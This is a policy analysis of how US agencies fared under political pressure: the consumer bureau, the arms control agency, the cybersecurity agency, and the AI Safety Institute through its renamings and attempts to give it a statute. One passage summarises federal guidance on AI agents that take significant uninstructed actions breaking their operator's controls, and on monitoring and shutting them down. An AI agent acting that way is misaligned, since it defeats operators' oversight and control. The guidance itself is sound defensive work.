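Vought's first weeks at the bureau resembled the start of USAID's closure. On February 10, 2025, he told employees to stop work altogether. Over the next three days the bureau dismissed all 182 employees who were on probation or fixed terms, and began preparing to lay off most of the others. It also moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 people being paid not to work, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

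The employees' union had sued on February 9, and the bureau agreed in court five days later to pause the dismissals. On March 28 Judge Jackson ordered it to reinstate staff, stop enforcing the work stoppage and issue no layoff notices. An appeals court loosened her order on April 11, allowing the bureau to lay off people it had specifically assessed as unnecessary for its legal duties. Six days later the bureau sent notices to more than 1,400 employees, about 87% of its workforce. The next day Jackson blocked the layoffs until she could decide whether the bureau had made such an assessment. The appeals court then restored the ban on layoffs while it considered the case.

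In August 2025 a three-judge panel sided with the administration, but its decision never took effect. The full appeals court threw it out in December and agreed to rehear the case.

Two features of the bureau helped the union. Dodd-Frank assigns the bureau specific tasks, such as running a unit for consumer complaints and offices for service members and older Americans, so judges could ask whether the remaining staff could perform them. The bureau also had money in reserve, so the administration couldn't justify layoffs by citing a lack of funds, at least until the dispute over earnings. Acting quickly also helped the union, which got its first court-approved pause within a week, before the bureau had sent any general layoff notices.

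Court orders blocking mass layoffs could not keep employees from leaving. The bureau's staff fell 28%, from 1,623 in April 2025 to 1,174 in March 2026, even though the mass layoffs were still blocked.

In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut that would leave the bureau with 556 people. In a memo, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, the bureau's deputy director cited the director's legal power to set the number of employees and argued that the bureau could still meet its obligations (Gradler, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected that the plan would cut enforcement staff by 80% and leave "an empty shell" (*Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*).

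In June the appeals court refused to let the new layoffs start immediately and sent the plan to Jackson for review. In July the two sides agreed to wait and let Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, decide whether to pursue the cuts, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB pauses planned workforce reduction* (2026). Johnson, a Capital One executive, was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Jackson put the case on hold until two days after the Senate confirms a director, or until January 4, 2027, if it has not confirmed one by then.

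Vought's time as acting director ran out on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026). On September 17, the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 to send Johnson's nomination to the full Senate (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

### What the bureau still does

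The bureau takes complaints from consumers and does some research. It also supervises and sues some companies, but much less than before. The table uses figures from the inspector general.

| Activity | Before | After the stop-work orders |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations of companies | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Monitoring between examinations | 559 reviews in 2024 | None started or resumed by January 2026 |
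| Investigations | 80 under way in February 2025, all paused | 2 new ones by January 2026 |
| Lawsuits already in court | 26 | 19 dropped, 7 continued |
| Staff travel | About $500,000 a month | About $2,500 a month |

(The number of lawsuits is the sum of those the bureau dropped and those it continued.)

Examiners must now also read each company a "humility pledge" before they begin. The complaints system works, but the cancellations damaged it. For more than two weeks in February 2025, the bureau did not pass complaints on to companies, and staff found out only when they returned to work in March. By June 2026, about 17,100 complaints needed manual handling, and about 3,800 of those had waited over a month.

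The inspector general found that the attempted dismissals had little effect on operations, because judges stopped them. The stop-work orders and new priorities had a much larger effect. Judges have less power over such orders and priorities, because Dodd-Frank sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. A director can approve 64 examinations where a predecessor would have approved 200 and still claim to be carrying out the law.

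This leaves the bureau partly hollowed out, though far less so than USAID, and easier to rebuild. A sympathetic director could restart examinations with more than a thousand experienced staff and ask for money up to the cap without waiting for Congress. Hiring back the rest of the workforce would be harder, because the 6.5% cap will stay in force until Congress passes a law to raise it.

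## Arms control and cybersecurity agencies: security missions and bipartisan support

The consumer bureau's founders wrote its protections into law. The last two supposed protections, a security mission and a bipartisan origin, depend more on how politicians see an agency.

In theory, a security mission protects an agency from cuts because politicians fear being blamed for the next attack, whether or not the agency could have prevented it. Cautious politicians may therefore spare an agency even if they doubt it does much good. The survival studies did not test this theory, and their wartime results cover agencies of every kind. USAID's strategic role did not save it, though foreign aid defends against attack only indirectly.

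An agency that both parties voted for should have fewer opponents after a change of government, and legislators who later oppose it will have to explain why they changed their minds.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both began with a security mission and votes from both parties. ACDA ended in 1999, and CISA lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025.

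### Do bipartisan laws last longer?

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003. It found that how long a program lasts and how much money it gets both depend on how far the party make-up of Congress has changed since the program began. This result applies only indirectly to agencies, because a program is usually smaller than an agency, and an agency can outlive many of its programs.

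Studies of repeal suggest a similar pattern. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead built a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and analysed how long laws survive, much as Lewis did for agencies. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports their finding that repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed a law and opinion in Congress moves left or right, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart ideologically.

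These findings support one step of the argument for bipartisanship, that a law is in more danger when its original supporters lose seats. They don't show that votes from both parties reduce the danger. Showing that would require comparing bipartisan laws with party-line laws after similar changes in Congress.

The closest evidence on that question goes against the argument. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined how long significant laws last before Congress amends them, looking at whether government was divided when a law passed and how much the House and Senate disagreed. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Maltzman and Shipan reason that a unified coalition can protect the policy it wants from later changes.

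That is plausible, because people who disagree can often pass a law only by leaving some of the argument for later, which gives each side a reason to reopen it. Moe made the related argument that opponents of an agency use their bargaining power to make it work badly.

But an amendment is much milder than a termination, and may even help an agency. Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed even if Congress strengthens it, so an agency whose powers grow every few years would look unstable by their measure. A diverse coalition also isn't quite the same as a bipartisan vote, because a party that controls the presidency and both houses can still pass a law with many votes from the other side, as the Democrats did when they created ACDA.

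Timing may matter more than either a security mission or bipartisan support. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that laws are most likely to be repealed in their first ten years, and that the chance then drops steeply as groups come to depend on them. He also finds that unified government is only a weak predictor of repeal. Repeal is much more likely when a united majority party has just returned from a long time out of power, because it has a backlog of laws it wants to undo. His main example is the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995.

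After the 2024 election, Ragusa expected two laws from 2022 to have a good chance of surviving: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises computer chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. He describes both as laws that nearly all Republicans opposed, but 17 Republican senators voted for the CHIPS Act and none for the Inflation Reduction Act. The two laws are therefore a small test of whether bipartisan support at passage helps a law survive. In July 2025 a Republican Congress increased the tax credit for chip factories and ended or cut short many of the clean energy credits.

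Companies and Republican districts benefited from both laws, so beneficiaries alone can't explain the difference. Ideology might, since many Republicans see chip factories as a matter of national security and clean energy as a Democratic cause. That view probably also explains why some of them voted for the CHIPS Act.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) began in September 1961. The Senate passed the bill creating it by 73 votes to 14, and the House by 290 to 54. There were more yes votes than Democrats in each house, so some Republicans must have supported it.

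President Kennedy wanted an agency that would bring him options other than building more weapons. Spurgeon Keeny's *In Memoriam*, an Arms Control Association editorial criticizing the agency's abolition, explains that Kennedy and his advisers considered the State and Defense Departments for this role and rejected both. They thought the State Department would put relations with friendly governments first, and that the Defense Department looked for security by acquiring arms. The law therefore made the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) independent and let its director go directly to the president.

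That independence sometimes mattered. Under Lyndon Johnson, ACDA kept working on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, while the State Department opposed it. Johnson was then able to go ahead with the treaty over the objections of major allies. ACDA also helped negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union under Richard Nixon and led the effort under Jimmy Carter.

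But the agency depended on presidents who wanted arms control. Keeny writes that under Ronald Reagan its leaders opposed arms control about as often as they supported it. George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state largely bypassed the agency. It kept its statute, mission and staff, but a president who wanted different advice could appoint different people or stop consulting it.

After the Cold War, ACDA had opponents in both parties, and the State Department wanted to absorb it. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, recalled in an oral history that Democrats and think tanks had also decided ACDA's time was over (ADST 2016). Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee after the 1994 election and set out to close ACDA, USAID and the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran cultural programs and broadcasting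 abroad.

Helms failed at first because the agencies' defenders could still block a law. *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (Epstein, Nowels and Hildreth, 1998) describes how Senate Democrats held up his bill in 1995. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed on a weaker bill, which would have made President Clinton choose one of the three agencies to abolish. Most people assumed he would choose ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill in April 1996, and the House failed to override the veto.

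The attack was already weakening the agency. Ledogar said the best people began to leave because they saw no future there. Few others wanted the senior jobs, since the Senate might never confirm them.

### The chemical weapons treaty

A year later, Clinton needed Helms's cooperation to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. The treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States had joined. Helms strongly opposed it and had kept it in his committee for months. He said he would block it unless the administration found a way to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997).

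On April 17 the Senate's leaders announced a debate on the treaty, and the next day the White House announced that ACDA and USIA would merge into the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reported.

Clinton said at the time that "there was no linkage between these two issues" (Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention News*). Officials who lived through the merger told ADST otherwise. Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA for about 25 years, said the White House made the deal to get the treaty to a vote, after up to two months of secret talks. Bruce Gregory, who worked for the government's advisory commission on public diplomacy, said Clinton's memoir confirms that the reorganisation was part of a deal. Helms's public threat and the dates fit their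 account, so there probably was a trade, even if nobody wrote it down.

Clinton gave up a security agency, ACDA, to get a security treaty. The State Department later listed that treaty among ACDA's achievements, according to the Acronym Institute. Rust thought it was better for ACDA to be independent but called the treaty "very important". A president who cares about security can still value a particular agency less than something else that serves the same purpose.

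In *Reinventing STATE, ACDA, USIA and AID* (1997), the White House presented the merger as an end to bureaucracies designed for the Cold War, and as a way to put arms control at the heart of foreign policy. This official case, which didn't mention a trade, had some merit. Epstein and colleagues note that the agencies had parallel press, legislative and administrative offices, and that merging them might help the secretary of state coordinate policy. But even the administration did not expect to save much money in the early years.

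Congress did not pass the law until late 1998, mainly because of an unrelated dispute over abortion and family planning abroad. Rust remembered no real opposition in Congress to the merger itself. ACDA closed at midnight on March 31, 1999.

ACDA's security mission did not help it do better than the other agencies Helms attacked. The table is based on Gregory's account and the work of Epstein and colleagues.

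| Body | Helms's attitude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | A main target | Kept, under the secretary of state's authority |
| ACDA | A main target | Merged, with its staff mostly together |
| USIA's information and exchange work | Mixed, and not a main target | Merged and spread across the State Department |
| International broadcasting | Supportive | Became independent |

Gregory thought USAID and the broadcasters were better at protecting their interests. He repeated a common verdict that Helms "had gone after USAID and hit USIA instead."

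ACDA should have been fairly safe by the measures in the survival studies. It had a statute and was 37 years old, far past the first decade, which Ragusa found to be dangerous for agencies. The president belonged to its founder's party, and the other party controlled Congress. All of this had helped ACDA survive the fight of 1995 and 1996, but it did not protect the agency once the president was willing to give it up.

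### Arms control inside the State Department

Nobody at ACDA lost their job in the merger. About 200 of its staff joined 50 or 60 State Department officials who did similar work, and together they formed two new bureaus, one for arms control and one for nonproliferation. Because the same people were still working on the same treaties, it was hard to accuse Clinton of leaving the country less safe.

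Rust found that the move had some advantages. State Department officials who had once ignored his calls now treated him as a colleague. He also pointed out that human rights and drug policy had no agencies of their own, so it wasn't obvious why arms control needed one.

But the government's top arms control official no longer had direct access to the president. ACDA's director had sat with the secretaries of state and defense at National Security Council meetings on arms control, and could go to the president against the secretary of state's wishes, though directors rarely did. The new under secretary could also attend council meetings, but could communicate with the president only through the secretary. Rust said that if the secretary sided with another part of the department, the issue went no further.

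The State Department reorganised again under George W. Bush, and Rust judged that its nuclear arms control function was "virtually eliminated". He blamed the administration's policies as well as the new structure. Had ACDA stayed independent, Bush would still have appointed its director. But the cuts attracted less attention because they did not require closing an agency. The department set up another arms control bureau in 2010 and dissolved it in July 2025.

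Keeny predicted in 1997 that arms control would not do well once the State Department controlled its budget and staff. He also wrote that if the merger failed, later presidents would have to bring ACDA back, but none has done so.

### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

CISA's origins were even less controversial than ACDA's. The agency helps protect federal computer networks, and it advises states and companies on defending power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Congress created it in November 2018 by renaming and reorganising part of the Department of Homeland Security. The bill passed both houses without a recorded vote, and Donald Trump signed it.

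However, an unrecorded vote is weak evidence of support. It shows that nobody cared enough to object, but no member had to take a position that would be awkward to abandon later.

CISA's election work soon became much more controversial than the rest of what it did. The government had classed election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election, so CISA helped state officials to secure them. During the 2020 election it also ran a web page that corrected false rumours about voting. On November 12, 2020, it published a statement in which election officials, including its own, called the election the most secure in American history. Trump was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, and five days after the statement he fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, whom he had appointed.

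Many Republicans also objected that CISA had passed reports of false election claims to social media companies, which they regarded as censorship by proxy. CISA said it left decisions about posts to the companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over these and other federal contacts with the companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

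For a few years, the security argument seemed to work. In December 2020, less than a month after Trump fired Krebs, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into several federal departments through software from the company SolarWinds. Congress gave CISA an extra $650 million the following March. CISA's regular budget rose from about $2 billion in 2021 to about $2.9 billion in 2023, and in 2022 Congress directed the agency to write rules requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks.

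Even then, CISA was not fully protected. In July 2023 it lost its power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants because Congress did not renew the program's authorization. The program was meant to keep terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Later that year, more than 100 House Republicans voted for an unsuccessful proposal to cut CISA's budget by a quarter.

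Trump's second administration first targeted CISA's election work. In February 2025 it put the agency's election security staff on leave and stopped funding a centre through which election officials shared warnings about threats. Its budget proposal for 2026 would have closed the election program and cut CISA's total funding by almost $500 million, about a sixth. The White House said CISA had focused more on censorship than on protecting critical systems, and that the cuts would return it to its core mission.

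CISA's losses went far beyond elections. It had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of the year, a fall of nearly 30%. The election team had been tiny, so most of the people who left had worked on something else. Many took the government's offers to resign. CISA also ended its support for a similar centre that helped state and local governments with general cybersecurity.

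Fear of blame should have been strong at the time, because American officials had recently discovered Chinese hackers inside the networks of several large telephone companies. A review board that CISA supported was investigating, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members on the first full day of the new administration. Trump nominated a permanent director for CISA in March 2025, but the Senate had not confirmed him by the end of the year.

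At that point CISA had been partly hollowed out but was far from termination, since it still had its statute, its name and most of its staff. It had become a target within seven years of its creation, during the period when Ragusa finds laws are most vulnerable. The president who cut it had also signed the law that created it. He would count as friendly to CISA by the survival studies' measures, and the bipartisan argument implies that he would have a stake in it.

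### What a security mission protects

Cybersecurity remained a popular cause throughout. The administration said it was refocusing CISA on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and presented the cuts as good for security. Clinton's White House had made a similar claim about arms control in 1997. In both cases, the security mission made the work itself hard to oppose, but politicians could still argue that another organisation, or a smaller one, would do it better.

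The security mission seems to have best protected the work that both parties accepted. CISA lost its election team almost at once but kept its role in protecting federal networks, though with fewer people. When Congress creates an agency, a broad label such as "security" can cover both bipartisan and contested work, and a later president can then decide which counts as the core. Appealing to security does little to help the agency's defenders, since the president appeals to it too.

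CISA also lost a much larger share of its staff in 2025 than the Department of Homeland Security as a whole, which barely shrank. CISA's rate of loss was closer to the Department of Education's. The administration's opinion of each agency's work seems to have mattered much more than whether the work counted as security.

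## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 with few of the protections of older agencies. No statute established it, Congress had to renew its funding every year, and its head had no fixed term. Its budget of about $10 million a year was less than half the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 budget. But it worked partly on threats to national security and had supporters in both parties. By late 2026 it had survived a change of president and two changes of name, although it had lost two directors within four months.

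### Created by a department

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI models. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies follow voluntarily. Two days later the department announced that it would set up an AI safety institute inside NIST, a decision Congress did not vote on.

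Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it. For the same reason, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could close, move or rename it on his own authority.

The institute could not regulate companies or demand access to their models, so it tested models with the companies' consent. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article, lists agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 and a consortium of more than 280 members, including major AI companies. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute also published draft guidelines and helped host the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had been an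 economic adviser in Biden's White House, left in February 2025.

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

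Estimates of its staff size differ widely. A software trade association said in February 2026 that Britain's institute had ten times as many people, while Transformer said in July that it had a little over three times as many.

### The first renaming

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that the center would stay inside NIST and serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and research on commercial AI.

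The new name dropped the word "safety", and the center's tasks changed to suit the new administration. The center would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

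Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the core mission was continuing under a new name and took this as a sign of bipartisan support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the change "more than cosmetic" and described a shift from safety towards standards and innovation.

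Both descriptions are partly right. The center kept its place and most of its work, so the renaming was not a termination. But the subjects of its published evaluations changed. In 2024 it reported on an American model. In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. That September the center published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported security weaknesses.

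The new mission gave the administration a reason to keep the center. An agency that had looked like a Biden project about the dangers of AI could now help the United States compete with China. Boin and colleagues found that this kind of change, ordered by an agency's political superiors rather than attempted by the agency alone, is fairly safe.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House had him removed after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

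Chris Fall took over and resigned after about three months. His departure was confirmed on July 20. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August that Fall had resigned, but he also cited reports in the same letter that the White House had forced out both men. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director. The center still had no permanent head in November.

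Burns's dismissal left a vacancy and created a wider hiring problem. Most people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If a past job at the wrong company disqualifies a candidate, the center has fewer experts to choose from, and it already struggles to match those companies' salaries.

In May, between the two departures, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

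### Left out of the main decisions

"CAISI isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined," Transformer concluded in July. Its main evidence was that the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision about Mythos and Fable, but in Transformer's account the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, several business leaders and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the test results apparently had little effect on the outcome.

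The center may also have found fewer weaknesses than its British counterpart, or at least received less credit for them. Companies usually publish a document describing each new model's risks and the tests it went through. The documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the center.

Meanwhile the administration gave related work to security agencies. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the results. The center had been running unclassified tests of the same abilities, so critics could now accuse it of duplicating other agencies' work,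 as critics of the Office of Technology Assessment had done.

### What the center stopped publishing

A body that cannot give orders has influence mainly through what it tells people. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. Two and a half weeks later, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its test results.

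Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to its new role. He wanted the center to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps outside researchers and companies build better tests. He also valued the center's reports on DeepSeek as warnings to American businesses against unsafe Chinese products.

Khanna's letter in August focused on reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had specifically called for that coverage. He gave Lutnick until September 1 to explain why the administration had removed two directors, deleted the page about testing agreements and blocked reports. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for disinformation.

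The halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. In November the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's own list of the center's news includes three evaluations from after the June order:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16
- a joint assessment with Britain's institute, in July, of the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot
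- an assessment of GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, on September 17

The last of these found that GLM-5.3 was better at cyberattacks than any other model whose weights anyone can download, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

All three models are Chinese. The list shows no evaluation devoted to an American model since the joint tests of 2024, so the center was publishing little about American models long before June. The order may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may have briefly stopped everything. Either way, the administration now seems content for the center to describe how dangerous Chinese models are, while the center tells the public almost nothing about the models most Americans use.

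The center has also continued to publish guidance that is recognisably about safety, even though the word is no longer in its name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The practices include monitoring for such behaviour, keeping evidence, being able to shut the agent down, and notifying the government. In November the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much an AI model improves what people can do.

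### The second renaming

The center was still using its 2025 name when it published the GLM-5.3 assessment on September 17, 2026. On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred term for artificial intelligence of any kind. By October 12, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

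This renaming changed much less than the first one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* keeps the sentence describing the center as industry's primary point of contact, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The order also affected agencies that have nothing to do with testing models. NASA, for example, has been updating its communications and now has an explainer called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). The new name is therefore poor evidence of favour or hostility towards the center.

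The table compares the three periods.

| | From November 2023 | From June 2025 | From autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Legal basis | Department's decision | Department's decision | Still no statute |
| Yearly appropriation | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
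| Head | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | In 2026: Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Main purpose | Safety tests and guidelines | Contact with industry, security risks, foreign models | Same as before |
| Published model evaluations | American | Chinese | None by early December |

### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer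 to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

The two men already had a role at the center, which Lutnick had invited them to help manage about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. Budd had also addressed his June letter to them, with only a copy to Lutnick.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, but pointed to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

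Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would do this kind of work. Others think being closer to Trump could make the center more prominent and bring it more money.

The center had little independence left to lose. Reporting to NIST did not stop the White House from removing Burns or the administration from restricting the center's publications. Its place in a standards agency also kept it far from the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Being closer to the president could therefore help, but, as with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, only under a president who wants the advice.

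The promise of more money has some basis too. Kratsios, one of the officials the center would answer to, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". But in November, the center's allocation was still $10 million.

Moving the officials could still do harm. A company may be less willing to share an unreleased model with people who work for the president, especially if its rivals have friends in the White House. Losing three senior people would also weaken what remains at NIST. And the next president could dismiss or ignore three White House staff members far more quietly than anyone could close a testing center.

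### Three attempts to give it a statute

In 2026 members of Congress proposed three ways of writing the center into law. Republicans and Democrats worked together on all of them.

| Proposal | Place and head of the center | Money per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young–Cantwell bill | In NIST, under NIST's director | No sum in the center's section | Introduced in February, not law |
| Great American AI Act | In the Commerce Department, with a director chosen by the secretary | $100 million | Draft, not introduced by July |
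| H.R. 9363 | In NIST, with a director chosen by the secretary | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee in June |

The Senate proposal, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, comes from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who had supported similar legislation before. It would give the center a long list of tasks, mostly helping companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for testing AI. The section on the center has no expiry date, so it would stay in force until Congress repealed it. But the section does not mention a head for the center and assigns the duties to NIST's director instead.

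One clause in that bill allows only the center and the company itself to access a company's confidential material, presumably to protect trade secrets. Read literally, it would also stop White House officials from looking at the material, which could make the clause more important than its sponsors probably intended.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license private organisations to audit the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

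The center lacks a group whose business depends on it, and licensing auditors would create one. Auditors who could not work without its licence would have a strong reason to oppose its closure. But the companies paying for the audits might come to resent the center, as English teachers resented paying for the General Teaching Council. Licensing may not come soon, because the draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought that provision too broad, and Transformer judged that it had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

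Obernolte therefore put the center into a separate bill, H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill had seven co-sponsors, five of them Republicans. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, shows no further action by mid-November. The bill will die if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

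The committee disagreed mainly about how much more money to give. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that limits how much new funding a bill can authorise, which capped this one at $20 million.

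Even $20 million would only be an authorization. Congress could pass the bill and go on appropriating $10 million, or nothing.

### What H.R. 9363 would have changed in 2026

H.R. 9363 would have stopped Lutnick from simply closing the center, but would not have prevented most of what happened to it in 2026.

It would not have kept Burns in the job, because the commerce secretary appoints the director, who must have relevant experience but has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The leadership provisions in the other two proposals don't add such protection either. It might survive *Trump v. Slaughter* because the center only tests models and gives advice, but none of the sponsors has tried to take advantage of this.

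The bill would not have kept the evaluations public either. The director must publish standards and guidelines, after consulting AI developers, but may publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who can be fired at any time is unlikely to publish a report over the White House's objections. The bill also bars the center from releasing information that a company has provided unless the company consents. Companies might refuse to cooperate without this protection, but it lets them keep some information from the public.

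The Young–Cantwell bill has a similar gap because it doesn't require any report on a particular model. It directs the center to publish tools and guidelines, and it allows NIST's director to release combined data that does not identify individual companies.

H.R. 9363 would do more about the center's lack of influence. Under the bill, the director "shall be included" in any interagency White House process on AI policy and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If it had been in force, Fall would have had a legal claim to take part in formal discussions of Mythos and Fable. Other officials could still have ignored Fall, though, and much of the struggle that Transformer describes took place through personal contacts.

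A required annual report to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages would make it a little harder to weaken the center without Congress noticing. The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte wanted to remove that limit but withdrew the proposal.

Its weakest feature is a clause that would end the whole section on the center five years after it became law. The survival studies disagree about how much an official end date endangers an agency. Expiry would not necessarily close the center, because the department could continue to run it without a statute, as it does now. But instead of having to pass a repeal, opponents would only need to block a renewal, as Senator Rand Paul did when CISA lost its power to regulate chemical plants.

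The funding and expiry dates don't quite match either. The bill authorises money through fiscal 2032, which ends in September of that year. If it had become law at the end of 2026, the section would have expired at the end of 2031, about nine months before the authorised funding ended.

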